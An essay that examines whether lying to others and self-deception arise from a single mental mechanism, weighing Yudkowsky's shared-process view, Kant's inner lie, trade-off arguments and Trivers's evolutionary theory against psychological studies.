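# Whether lying to others and deceiving oneself are one mechanism

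## What lying and self-deception are, and what "one mechanism" could mean

People lie to each other, and they also come to believe pleasant things about themselves that their own evidence does not support. We use the same verb for both, as when we say that a man lies to his wife about his drinking and also lies to himself about it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the two have more in common than the verb. If one mechanism produces both, a person who stops lying to others might also come to see himself more accurately. If not, strict honesty might do nothing for his self-knowledge, or might even harm it.

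Suppose a woman nearly misses a flight, reaching the gate with ten minutes to spare. At dinner that week, she tells her friends that the door was closing as she ran up. She knows it wasn't, but the story is better that way. She tells it again at work and at a wedding. Two years later, she remembers the door closing and would swear to it.

In *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* (2000), the psychologists Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh begin from much the same intuition, that people embellish such stories for drama or humour and, after enough retellings, can no longer tell what happened from what they added. The embellishing, at least, is common. For *Spinning the stories of our lives* (2004), Marsh and Tversky had participants record what they told others about events in their own lives. The participants labelled 61% of their retellings as distorted, because they had exaggerated,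 played down, left out or added something, but called only 42% inaccurate. They therefore considered at least 19% of their retellings distorted but not inaccurate. According to In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*, an article on memory in conversation, participants who told a story more than once changed it 76% of the time and put the changes down to the different audiences.

The woman's lie ended at some point between the dinner and the second anniversary of the flight. Whether self-deception began at that point depends on what the term means.

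### The terms

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to get someone else to believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), and it depends on what the speaker believes rather than on the facts. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but it happens to be true. He has still lied. By the same reasoning, the woman's sentence about the closing door was a lie at the dinner but is no longer one two years later.

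The traditional definition also requires that a lie be addressed to another person, so strictly speaking nobody can lie to himself, though Immanuel Kant did write of "internal lies". But a definition of the word "lie" cannot show that different things go on in the mind when people fool others and when they fool themselves.

Deceiving others means intentionally causing or sustaining in them a belief that one does not hold oneself, by lying or by other means. Someone can deceive with a wedding ring, a packed suitcase, or even a true sentence. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied, but if John concludes, as she hopes, that she has not seen Valentino, she has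 deceived him. Deceiving, unlike lying, requires success, since a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

Self-deception is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), philosophers dispute virtually every aspect of it, including its definition. On a workable definition, a person deceives herself when she holds a belief against the weight of her evidence because some motive has biased how she handled that evidence. One of the encyclopedia's examples is Allison, who believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, although most of what Allison has seen suggests otherwise. She misreads that evidence because she wants her daughter to be well, or fears that she is not.

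The definition refers to a motive but leaves open whether the person had a plan. In *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception* (2023), the Munich philosopher Anna Wehofsits treats intentions as one kind of motive; many motives operate without the person being aware of them. A definition based on motives therefore allows that self-deception could be a kind of inner lie. It also covers beliefs the person would rather not hold, as when a jealous husband convinces himself on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair.

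Motivated reasoning is searching for, weighing or remembering evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, whom Wehofsits quotes, distinguished two kinds of goal people can have when they reason. People with an accuracy goal use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to yield the conclusion they want. People usually deceive themselves through motivated reasoning, but motivated reasoning does not always result in self-deception. For example, a person might look only for good news about her health when she is in fact healthy and the stronger evidence has supported that all along.

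With these terms, we can divide the woman's story into more than two stages. At the dinner she lied. If her memory then changed simply because she had rehearsed one version many times, she is now innocently mistaken, not deceiving herself. But suppose her husband, who was there, says that the door was open, and she dismisses this evidence because she likes being someone who has narrow escapes. She is then deceiving herself, because she has a motive for protecting her belief from the evidence. The change of memory looks the same from outside in both versions, which makes self-deception hard to measure.

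A self-model is what someone believes about their own abilities, motives, feelings and past conduct. Much self-deception is about the self-model, and Wehofsits argues that even distorted beliefs about other people often protect it. On this view, parents who overrate their children are probably protecting their picture of themselves.

An honesty norm is a person's or group's rule against lying to or misleading others. Nearly every society has one. Le and Chopik (2025) write in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* that truthful communication is widely seen as moral and desirable in all kinds of relationships, though personal and social pressures often hinder it. Norms vary in what they forbid. In *Meta-Honesty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, discusses a code against saying anything literally false. Mary's answer to John would satisfy that code but break a rule against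 misleading people. Yudkowsky says one advantage of the code is that a speaker who keeps checking each sentence for truth also works against distortions in his own thinking.

That last step is an empirical claim, and it does not follow from what honesty is. An assertion can be honest without being true, as Dougherty (2024) points out in *Honesty and the Truth*, and true without being honest. A man who sincerely believes he is a fine listener breaks no rule against lying when he says so, even if he often interrupts people. He can follow a strict norm of honesty for decades and still be badly wrong about himself.

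### Why self-deception looks impossible if it is a lie to oneself

Taken most literally, "lying to oneself" means deceiving oneself in exactly the way one person deceives another. Neil Van Leeuwen's reference article *Self-Deception* lists two things that seem true of any deceptive communication. The deceiver believes the opposite of what he conveys, and he intends the other person to form a false belief. Each creates a paradox when deceiver and victim are the same person. The philosopher Alfred Mele gave the two paradoxes their usual names.

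The static paradox concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* uses the example of a man who deceives himself into thinking that he is the world's next Proust. As the deceiver he must believe that he is not, and as the victim he must believe that he is, so he believes and disbelieves the same thing at the same time.

People hold many inconsistent beliefs without noticing, because they never compare them. But it seems impossible to hold two contradictory beliefs in full awareness, and to judge "I am the next Proust, and I am not". Someone who deceives others is normally well aware of the truth he is hiding, so if self-deception works the same way, the self-deceiver would have to be fully aware of both beliefs.

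The dynamic paradox concerns how he gets there. To carry out a plan to deceive himself, the man has to know the plan, but he can't fall for it unless he is ignorant of it. A confidence trickster would fail if his victim could hear his every thought, and the would-be Proust is in that situation with himself. Wehofsits regards this paradox as a psychological improbability rather than a true contradiction, since people do sometimes talk themselves into things on purpose.

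A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception cannot happen. Most accept that it does and try to avoid the paradoxes, either by dividing the mind or the timeline into parts that do not share information, or by giving up the comparison with deceiving others.

The paradoxes count against one version of the one-mechanism idea, in which the self-deceiver, like a liar, knows the truth and follows a plan. They do not rule out a simpler process that shapes both speech and belief without any plan, such as a habit of shifting one's account of events toward a more convenient version. But if the shift happens before the speaker notices it, she does not believe her statement to be false, and by the traditional definition she has not lied. Anyone who defends a shared process therefore has to show that it also operates in people who know they are lying.

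### Three claims under one phrase

"One mechanism" can mean at least three things, and arguments about honesty often slide between them.

- **Same process:** whatever goes on in the mind when a person lies to others also goes on when she deceives herself.
- **Service:** one of the two exists because it helps with the other.
- **Influence:** doing one changes how much, or how well, a person does the other.

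The same-process claim could be true even if the other claims are false. A single process might produce flattering versions of events both for a person to tell others and for her to remember. Neither lying nor self-deception would have to exist for the sake of the other, and the lies she tells could leave her private beliefs unchanged.

Self-deception could help people deceive others without sharing a process with lying. Self-deception might run on selective attention and forgetting, and lying on planning and self-control, yet self-deception could still have spread among human ancestors because it made them more convincing. That benefit could since have disappeared, as it did with goose bumps, which evolved because raised hair kept our furrier ancestors warm but no longer warm us. In that case, self-deception would have originated in the deception of others even though self-deceivers today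 are no more persuasive than anyone else.

Influence could hold even if both of the other claims fail. Wehofsits describes a sequence that fits Eleanor, the philosopher Roy Dings's example of a woman who drops the names of well-known authors because she wants to be highly intellectual. Suppose Eleanor has had to admit to herself that she is not, but she deliberately convinces her friends that she is. Later she forgets that she misled them, takes their admiration as independent evidence, and believes in her own brilliance again. Deceiving others has helped her deceive herself, but only because she forgot what she had done and trusted her friends in the ordinary way. The order of events matters because, Wehofsits argues, a person cannot fully deceive others and fully deceive herself about the same fact at the same moment. Once she believes the falsehood, she is merely passing on her own error.

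Even if lying and self-deception share a process, being honest with others will help people think more clearly only if restraint in lying carries over to self-deception. A person might learn to stop a falsehood just before speaking without changing whatever produced it. She would then lie less to her friends but understand herself no better. Brain scans showing the same regions active in lying and self-deception could not settle whether restraint carries over.

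### Four views and what they predict

Yudkowsky proposed in 2009 that the same mental process produces both lies to others and self-deception. If this shared-process view is right, resisting one should help a person resist the other.

The strategic view holds that self-deception evolved because people who believe a falsehood are better at convincing others of it. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested this idea in 1976 in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, according to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*.

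Defenders of the trade-off view expect that the less people allow themselves to lie to others, the more they distort their own beliefs. Katja Grace argues for this view in *Know thyself vs. know one another*. Christiano (2016) traces many apparent biases to a strong desire to look good combined with a limited ability to lie, in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*.

On the separate-processes view, self-deception is biased belief formation, which is a different kind of process from lying. The two can still support each other, as in Eleanor's case.

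The table shows what we would expect if each view were true. Some entries are inferences from a view's main claim, because its defenders have not addressed every question.

| Question | Shared-process view | Strategic view | Trade-off view | Separate-processes view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two look alike in brain, body and personality? | Yes. Frequent liars should also be frequent self-deceivers. | Not in the body. People who believe what they say should lack the liar's signs of strain. | Not in personality. People who refuse to lie should deceive themselves more. | Only as far as both draw on general abilities such as memory. |
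| Do people deceive themselves in order to persuade? | The view does not depend on it. | Yes, and it works. | Often, when they want to look good and will not lie. | Sometimes, but fear, comfort or desire is motive enough. |
| Does lying change the liar's beliefs? | Yes. Indulging the habit in speech should strengthen it in thought. | Yes, when the liar has a lot to gain by convincing someone. | Not much. An open lie removes the need to adjust the belief. | It can, through memory and the reactions of other people. |
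| Does an honesty norm improve self-knowledge? | Yes. | Probably not. Sincere falsehoods still pay. | No, it makes self-knowledge worse. | Only if it changes how people handle evidence. |

Several of these views could be right at once. The strategic and trade-off views are quite compatible, because both hold that private beliefs change to meet an audience's demands. The question about brain, body and personality is probably the weakest test of the four. Almost any two mental activities share some machinery, so a modest similarity would be consistent with every view. The question about honesty norms divides the views most sharply, because the shared-process and trade-off views predict opposite effects from the same rule.

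## The view that one process produces both kinds of lie

Yudkowsky arrived at the shared-process view by paying attention to how he talks. He published it in 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning well, after two years of essays that had said little about honesty toward others. Probability theory doesn't require a good reasoner to tell other people what he thinks, but the people Yudkowsky knew who tried hardest to be rational were also unusually honest, or at least, he added, had unusually bad social skills. He wanted to explain why.

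### A circuit for lying in general

Yudkowsky believes what he writes, because he can check a sentence before he publishes it. His speech is less reliable, because he sometimes speaks before he has had time to check his words and describes an event as slightly closer to the way it should have happened. He used to miss these changes, and he suspects that most people never notice theirs and believe the improved version.

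Yudkowsky caught himself doing this while writing the essay. He was describing a conversation in which he had asked a man whether telling the truth had hurt him in the past. The man had said yes in some form, but Yudkowsky didn't remember his exact words, and "Of course" seemed better because it would make the sentence flow more smoothly. Because he was writing, he had time to notice this. He thinks that if he had been speaking, he would have just reported that the man said "Of course".

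His argument from such cases has four steps:

1. The distortion in speech is fast and unchosen, and it happens when the facts are inconvenient.
2. Private rationalisation, in which a person finds reasons for what he already wants to believe, feels much the same from the inside.
3. The same brain hardware therefore probably runs in both cases. Yudkowsky calls it a circuit for lying in general.
4. Someone who resists the circuit in conversation is also resisting it in thought, and someone who indulges it in conversation is indulging it in thought.

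The fourth step uses a guess about the brain as a reason to be honest. If it is right, people can practise thinking clearly by being honest in every conversation.

Yudkowsky did not claim to have shown any of this. His evidence is introspective, and the shared circuit is only his second guess at why rational people tend to be honest. His first guess is that they respect the truth, which would explain their honesty without a shared circuit. Similarly, people who care about their health may both run and cook their own meals, but this doesn't imply that one mechanism produces both behaviors.

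Yudkowsky also expected honesty to have drawbacks. Practising it probably makes a person better at discovering truths but worse at detecting other people's lies, and anyone who wanted only the second skill should apprentice himself to a con man. Telling the truth is also harder for some people than for others. Yudkowsky writes for a living and got the top score on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admissions test, so he can often phrase an unwelcome truth gently where someone else would need a lie. He therefore declined to judge people who tell white lies. He made the same point later in *Meta-Honesty*, where he says he never urged the rule against literal falsehood on anyone else. When a friend asks "How are you?" on a terrible day, a quick talker can truthfully answer "Getting along", while a slower one has to choose between "Fine", "Horribly" and an awkward silence.

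### How protecting one falsehood leads to others

The year before, in *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008), Yudkowsky had made a different argument, which does not depend on the brain. He argues that because facts are connected, a false claim conflicts with many true ones. Anyone determined to protect the false claim therefore has to oppose those truths as well, and eventually the rules of reasoning that support them.

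His example is a man who believes that there is a dragon in his garage. A friend asks for his evidence. The man sees no need for any, and the friend replies that beliefs in general require evidence. The argument then goes through three stages:

- The man makes an exception. Perhaps other beliefs need evidence, but people may believe what they like about dragons.
- The friend explains why there can be no exception. To draw an accurate map of a city, someone has to walk the streets and record what he sees. If he stays in his living room and draws lines at random, the map will almost certainly be wrong, and the same is true of a map with a dragon on it.
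- The man seizes on "almost". If there is still a chance, he says, he doesn't have to give up his belief.

He was wrong only about his garage at first, but he has since adopted a standard that would let him keep practically any belief, because hardly anything is absolutely certain. If he applies it consistently, he will also make worse decisions about his health and money.

Yudkowsky writes that the process is the same whether a person is lying to others or to himself. He describes creationists as moving from false claims about particular facts to false claims about evolution, and then to false claims about what scientists mean by a "theory".

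Lying to others and deceiving oneself differ in what happens in the liar's head. An embezzler who falsifies his employer's accounts has to know the real figures, or the false ones won't add up. He hides the truth from the auditor but keeps track of it himself. His own beliefs are at risk only if he starts to accept the excuses he makes in public. The man with the dragon keeps no such separate record of the truth. So the argument gives some reason to think that lying can lead to self-deception, but it does not show that one process produces both.

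A commenter on a later repost of the essay raised the familiar paradox of lying to oneself, but the argument avoids it. The man in the example can deceive himself just by treating each challenge as an attack, without ever knowing that the dragon is unreal.

Yudkowsky probably overstates how tightly facts are connected. His example was someone who picks up a pebble in a driveway and tells a geologist that it came from a beach. He assumed the geologist would see the mismatch. A geologist then told him that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so the lie would have worked, and Yudkowsky added the correction to the essay. Many everyday falsehoods likewise conflict with few other facts. The woman who remembers the aircraft door closing may have to dismiss her husband's memory, but she doesn't have to change her view of what counts as evidence. The argument works best for beliefs that other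 people keep challenging and that the believer refuses to give up. Yudkowsky himself says that a false belief need not do lasting harm if the person drops it on discovering the mistake.

### Kant's inner lie

Kant treated lying and self-deception as two forms of one vice. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he counted lying as a violation of a duty to oneself, even if it hurts nobody else. According to *Towards a Holistic View of Self-Deception in Kant's Moral Psychology* (Zanchet, 2022), Kant thought a person tells an outer lie by declaring to someone else what he does not believe, and an inner lie by making an insincere declaration to himself. Kant imagined the conscience as a judge who hears these inner declarations.

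One of his inner liars finds that he does not believe in a divine judge, but professes the belief inwardly anyway, because doing so can do no harm and might win him favour if such a judge exists. Another believes in the judge and flatters himself that he reveres the divine law, when he only fears punishment.

Kant complained that people excuse such inner lies as mere weakness, like a lover's blindness to the faults of the woman he adores. He thought they deserved serious blame because untruthfulness spreads from this "rotten spot" into a person's dealings with others. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on Kant and lying, Timmermann (2025) notes that Kant had used the same phrase for lying in a 1796 essay. Kant also thought it significant that the Bible traces the origin of evil to the serpent's lie rather than to Cain's murder of his brother.

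Kant had already described the inner dishonesty in more detail in *Religion within the Bounds of Mere Reason* (1793). He observes that many people who have done nothing terrible credit their good character. They never ask whether they were lucky, or lacked the temperament or the opportunity for the crimes they see others commit. For example, a clerk might be proud that he has never stolen, when he has never been left alone with the cash. Kant writes that this dishonesty, "by which we humbug ourselves", extends outward to the deception of others.

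For Kant, then, dishonesty starts with deceiving oneself and spreads to what one tells others. Yudkowsky's practical advice works only if honest speech also makes thought more honest, and Kant could be right even if it doesn't. The clerk is also an awkward case for a theory of lying, because if he tells his friends that he is incorruptible, he believes it, and so misinforms them without lying.

Donald Wilson's *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics* gives Yudkowsky some support, because it describes a way that deceiving others can make it easier to deceive oneself. It defends a reading of Kant on which people learn a good deal about themselves from the opinions of friends and the wider community, and spoil this source when they misrepresent themselves. A man who loses his job because he keeps missing deadlines, for example, might tell his friends that he resigned on principle.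 If he had told them the truth, they might have said that he is late for everything. Instead they admire his integrity, which makes it easier for him to believe in it himself.

That is a good reason to expect honesty with others to help with self-knowledge, even if the two kinds of lie share no circuit. But it depends on having friends who notice things and are willing to say them, so even a scrupulously honest man would gain little if his friends only flattered him.

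Kant might also have disliked Yudkowsky's way of watching himself. According to Wilson, Kant warned that people who spy on the involuntary course of their own thoughts and feelings risk mental illness. He recommended careful reflection on conduct and motives instead.

Kant admitted that the paradox of deceiving oneself on purpose made inner lies hard to explain. His commentators still disagree about how far his comparison with outer lies holds. Zanchet cites the philosopher Laura Papish, who thinks the comparison is unhelpful. On Papish's reading, Kant's self-deceiver cannot simply deny what he knows, so he turns his attention to some other, poorly supported thought and breaks the normal rules for forming beliefs. Zanchet defends the comparison, but mainly as an account of why both kinds of lie are wrong, since in each the person gives up truthfulness and with it his dignity as a moral being.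 She grants that the two work differently. If so, Kant gives much more support to the view that they are one vice than to the view that they share one mechanism.

### Similar feelings, different causes

A fast distortion in speech and a fast distortion in thought could feel alike and have different causes, just as seasickness and food poisoning can feel alike even though one comes from motion and the other from bacteria. Yudkowsky might notice through introspection that a convenient version of events has occurred to him, but he can't learn that way what produced it.

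The better argument for his view comes from the "Of course" example, where the resemblance is more than a feeling. A false detail came to mind because it was convenient, before he had said it or come to believe it. He would have misled his listeners if he had said it aloud, and misremembered the conversation if he had accepted it without thinking. Whatever suggested the detail could plausibly have led to either result.

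But this covers only part of lying. Yudkowsky's examples are all quick and unplanned, and the changes he doesn't notice before he speaks are not lies in the strict sense. An embezzler who spends a weekend preparing false accounts seems to be doing something very different. A defender of the view could reply that small improvements to a story are far more common than planned frauds, and Marsh and Tversky's participants described most of their own retellings as distorted. That is a fair reply, but it narrows the claim, because a process that produces convenient versions of events need not be a circuit for lying in general.

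A reader commenting on the 2009 essay raised another reason why introspection is a poor guide. He found his own self-deceptions much harder to see than his lies, so he could not tell whether the two rose and fell together. The same problem affects everyone who described their own experience in that discussion, on either side. For example, one reader said he was good at lying and extremely honest with himself, but a successful self-deceiver would say the same.

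### Whether the habit carries over

Restraint in speech might still leave private thought unchanged. Another reader noticed the same distortions in himself, probably in his teens, and began rehearsing his sentences before saying them. He was not sure this made him less of a liar, but it did make him say less, because most of the sentences no longer seemed worth saying once he had reviewed them.

Yudkowsky's description of himself also gives some reason for doubt. He says he seems almost a different person when he types and edits than when he speaks, and that he is more honest and more rational in writing. He meant this to illustrate how honesty and rationality go together, but having more time to check what he writes would explain both differences. After years of careful writing, he still could not, by his own account, speak only the truth. If the habit of honesty carries over so imperfectly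 from writing to speech, we should be cautious about assuming that it carries over from speech to private thought.

Several readers nevertheless thought that one process produces both kinds of lie. One argued that the brain cannot keep lying to others separate from lying to oneself, so each reinforces the other. Another proposed that telling the truth by default becomes a habit that reduces inner lies, though he admitted that he could not prove it and that it might be true only of him. A third decided to be more honest after reading the essay and reported about a year later that he thought more clearly at social events, which he attributed to no longer having to invent lies and keep track of them. If he was right, honesty freed some of his attention, which is a benefit but not evidence of a shared process.

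The best case for transfer depends on what the honest person practises. Someone who follows the practice in *Meta-Honesty* and asks whether each sentence is true has to think about the facts, as he would if he were examining the belief in private, so he practises more than restraint. But he can easily slip into asking the less demanding question of whether the sentence matches what he already thinks. A man who wrongly considers himself a good listener can answer yes to that question every time.

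A rule against false statements does not always encourage clear thinking, either. One reader of the 2009 essay had tried for a long time never to say anything false, so he filled his speech with caveats. They made him sound less confident than he was, and he suspected that they also made it easier to misremember how confident he had been. Another person, replying to a later LessWrong essay, had resolved as a child never to lie and became very good at deceptive half-truths, selective exaggeration and omission. The rule did not obviously make either person clearer about what they believed.

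### The liar who keeps careful track

If one process produces both kinds of lie, skilled liars should be confused about the truth, but some lies seem to require the liar to know it clearly. A reader of the 2009 essay argued that choosing what to say and forming accurate beliefs are separate problems with different standards of success, and that a person can do better at both by working on them separately.

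The later LessWrong essay *Following the oath of Bene Gesserit Truthsayers won't get you lie-detection powers* contains a good example of someone lying without, as far as they could tell, losing track of what they thought. The essayist's high school required weekly charity work and a five-hundred-word reflection on it. For the last assignment, the essayist wrote about a thousand words politely explaining why the programme had failed, which made the vice-principal furious. That night the essayist wrote a replacement that said exactly what the vice-principal wanted to hear, and afterwards remarked that they didn't believe a word of it.

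The same person finds job interviews far more confusing. There they feel pressure to mix true statements with exaggerations and half-truths, and to sound confident about the mixture. The confidence comes largely from convincing themselves for a while, and it does not always wear off afterwards. They conclude that someone who must lie should tell a plain falsehood and label it clearly in their own mind. (The man Yudkowsky had questioned about being hurt by the truth went further and recommended practising lies.)

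A defender of the shared-process view can make two replies. First, a careful liar has to keep one version of events for other people and another for himself, and he may not manage that for years or across dozens of lies. The essayist's assignment took one evening and had no follow-up. Second, the essayist agrees with Yudkowsky that strict literal honesty helps people notice when they are lying to themselves, and considers clearly labelled falsehoods a weaker substitute.

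Still, the example suggests that Yudkowsky's view needs narrowing. The essayist's trouble comes much more from blurring true and false together than from deliberate invention, and that blurring is close to what Yudkowsky noticed in his own speech. If so, a flattering half-truth in an interview would threaten a person's judgement more than an assignment they knew to be entirely false.

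## The view that self-deception exists to help deceive others

A job applicant who talks himself into believing his own exaggerations may sound more convincing at the interview, but he leaves with a less accurate idea of what he can do. It is hard to see why such a mind would evolve. People evolved eyes that can pick out ripe fruit among leaves and ears that can locate a snapping twig. An animal that distorted this information before using it would seem to lose the advantage of accurate senses.

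Robert Trivers, who proposed the strategic view, came across this puzzle in his early twenties. He was reading Darwin at the time, while a close friend who wanted to be a psychoanalyst was reading Freud. He later told the journalist Gareth Cook, in *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, that some of his friend's talk of denial and repression had sounded loony. But he knew from everyday life that denial was powerful, and he couldn't see what its benefit was.

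Robert Trivers proposed this view in 1976, in one sentence of his foreword to *The Selfish Gene*. If animals commonly deceive each other, selection will favour those that are good at spotting deceit. It will then also favour deceivers who give less away, and a deceiver who doesn't know what he is hiding is the least likely to reveal it. So selection might favour some self-deception, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious" to keep them from showing. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the sentence in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011) and suggests that it may have the highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences.

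The argument depends on there being others to deceive. Trivers thought it would be difficult, and perhaps hopeless, to explain why a solitary animal would misrepresent the world to itself.

### Keeping the truth out of consciousness

Trivers developed the idea in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), which defines self-deception as the active misrepresentation of reality to the conscious mind. In his model, a person stores both a true and a false version of a fact. He described the conscious mind as partly a social front. Other people observe it first and notice signs of the unconscious mind only later, if ever, so the false version tends to be conscious and the true one unconscious.

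Suppose a man is lying to you about something you care about. You could look for the stress of lying in his eyes, his voice or, if you could reach his hands, the sweat on his palms. You can't detect the deception this way if he is unaware of it, because he won't feel that stress.

Trivers expected this kind of self-deception to flourish in at least five situations:

- **Denying a deception in progress.** The man with dry palms is an example.
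- **Doing something selfish in the background.** A lecturer gives an honest lecture and pockets the chalk without noticing.
- **Self-promotion.** Trivers cites surveys in which 80% of American high school seniors rated their leadership ability above average and 94% of professors put themselves in the top half of their profession.
- **Biased theories about social life.** A husband and wife may agree that one of them is a long-suffering altruist and the other hopelessly selfish, but disagree about which is which.
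- **False accounts of one's own intentions.** Trivers would want to travel to some place but be unable to justify the expense. He would then leap at a chance to visit somewhere near it, and think of the first place only when he had arrived and the extra distance was easy to justify.

The lecturer with the chalk was Trivers himself. He discovered that he was an unconscious petty thief when he kept finding other people's pens, matches and lighters in his pockets. Once he took a Jamaican school principal's complete set of keys off the desk between them. He thought being unaware of the thefts helped him, because he could act surprised if anyone challenged him and the rest of his behaviour would stay natural. He almost never stole from an empty office, where he would see his hand move toward a good pen, tell himself that this would be stealing, and stop.

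That last detail fits a theory about audiences, although Trivers guessed instead that he took the owner's presence as a kind of consent. But ordinary absent-mindedness would explain most of the story. Trivers also pocketed his own chalk, which deceived nobody and left him without any for his lectures. The survey figures are not much stronger evidence. Some of the professors may have been boasting, and others may have sincerely judged themselves by whatever they did well.

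Trivers never claimed that all self-deception serves to deceive others. He thought some of it might begin in childhood. A parent who provides little care may put on a great show of affection, and a child who refuses to go along with it risks getting even less care. The child may therefore come to believe the parent's version of the relationship, and this belief may cause trouble long after the child has stopped depending on the parent.

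### What the self-deceiver gains

The fullest statement of the theory is *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011), published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints articles together with critical commentaries. The article describes four advantages of self-deception. The example of a man selling a used car whose gearbox is about to fail can show how they differ.

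A seller who knows the gearbox is faulty may be nervous that the buyer will find out, and his voice may rise. He can try to suppress this, but then he may seem stiff and rehearsed. If he believes the gearbox is sound, he isn't nervous about being found out, so he has nothing to suppress.

Lying also takes mental effort. A seller who knows the gearbox is faulty has to keep the truth in mind while saying something else, invent answers that fit what the buyer may already have heard, and remember those answers later. This leaves him less attention for everything else, and the effort may show in slow or halting answers. A seller who believes the gearbox is sound avoids this effort because he only has to say what he thinks.

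A week after the sale, the gearbox fails. People usually forgive a mistake more readily than a fraud, so a buyer who decides that the seller didn't know may ask for only some of the money back. A fraudulent seller can also plead ignorance, but he would have to lie again to do so.

Confidence can be an advantage even when a person isn't telling a particular lie. According to von Hippel and Trivers, people who overrate themselves display more confidence than their abilities justify, and this brings them many social benefits. A car seller who is bad at judging cars might still win customers because he seems sure of himself. This part of the theory bears most directly on the self-model, because the false belief is about the person's own abilities.

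Trivers thought that self-deception also harms people, generally by making them misunderstand reality, especially social reality. He offered the crash of Air Florida Flight 90 as an extreme case. During take-off the co-pilot repeatedly pointed out contradictory instrument readings while there was still time to stop. The pilot spoke only once, to offer a false explanation for them. Trivers suggested that the pilot's casual, overconfident approach may have served him well in many minor situations before it led to a fatal crash. He conceded that such cases are suggestive at best, because investigators study disasters in retrospect. The theory allows for them, because selection could favour a trait that occasionally kills its owner if its benefits outweighed its disadvantages on average in the past.

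Butterworth, Trivers and von Hippel restated the theory in *The better to fool you with* (2022). They again argued that self-deception removes mental load and the signs that might give a liar away, and they predicted that people deceive themselves most when they most need to persuade someone. This prediction makes the theory easier to test than a claim about the distant past.

### How one person can be both deceiver and deceived

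The theory would face the static paradox if self-deception required the seller to know and not know about the gearbox at the same time. Von Hippel and Trivers offer two ways to avoid this paradox.

One explanation is that the seller never learned the truth. He put off having the car inspected, blamed the cold weather when the gearbox ground, and remembers only the winter days when it ran smoothly. He biased his search for information, his interpretation of it and his memory, without ever having to believe two contradictory things. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that if a person can deceive a buyer by leaving out an important fact, he can deceive himself by avoiding it.

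There is good evidence that people mislead themselves in such ways. In *Motivated skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a strip of paper to dip in their saliva as a test for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students who thought this meant they had the deficiency waited longer for a change, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who thought it meant they were healthy. In *Getting what you want by revising what you had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who had taken a study-skills course that helped them little. The students later remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course seem to have worked. But the students in these experiments weren't trying to persuade anyone, so the results leave open whether people mislead themselves in order to persuade others.

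The other way to avoid the paradox is to divide the mind. Von Hippel and Trivers point to separations between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes. Trivers's favourite example was an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, who played people recordings of voices and asked which were their own. Hearing one's own voice causes a relatively large jump in the skin's electrical response. Some people denied that a voice was theirs even though their skin showed this response, and others claimed a stranger's voice without showing it. People who had been feeling bad about themselves denied their own voices more often, and those who had been feeling good claimed other people's voices more often.

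This result is ingenious, but a jump in skin response doesn't show that a person holds a belief. It might come from an early stage of recognition that stopped short of "that's me". Trivers also noted that a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to reach the brain and about 500 to reach consciousness, which he called all the time in the world for changes and deletions. The delay allows time for editing, but it doesn't show that the editing favours what a person wants to believe.

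Pinker thinks the theory needs a divided mind. Nobody would say that a thermostat that reads too high is deceiving itself, and he sees no more reason to say so of a person who merely has a biased belief. He thinks self-deception requires both an accurate representation and a false one, and the part of the mind with the accurate one has to control what the other part learns. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that two representations are not necessary.

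The disagreement affects how much self-deception would harm the self-deceiver. A seller who never found out about the gearbox may drive his children around in the car if the sale falls through. If he stored the truth somewhere, he might recover it once he no longer had a buyer to convince. Self-deception would therefore do him less harm in Pinker's version, but that version requires a much more complex mechanism, and most of the evidence for self-deception is evidence of simple bias.

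### Whether people are good enough at catching liars

Trivers's 1976 argument depends on people being good at spotting deceit, but in experiments they are bad at it. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed a large body of studies in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If liars rarely give themselves away, our ancestors had little reason to accept the disadvantages of false beliefs in order to hide their lies.

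Von Hippel and Trivers answer that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies. In a typical study the liar is a stranger with little to lose, and the judge can't ask him any questions. For most of human history, people mainly lied to relatives and neighbours, who had known them for years and would keep asking questions. The 2022 restatement supports this answer because it emphasises cues that vary from one liar to another. For example, a man's wife might know that he rubs his ear when he lies, which a stranger couldn't know.

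This reply is plausible, though close relationships also make people more trusting, and a trusting wife may never look for signs of a lie. A defender could add that we should expect poor detection if the ability to lie has evolved faster than the ability to detect lies. That would make the theory harder to refute, since both good and poor detection would then count in its favour.

If people really are poor lie detectors, the theory should rest more on reduced punishment and the benefits of confidence, and less on hiding the nervous signs that Trivers started with. People often learn of a lie from a witness, a receipt or a mechanic, and a calm voice doesn't help against any of these. But a seller who sincerely didn't know may still be punished less, and confidence may still attract customers who never suspected a lie.

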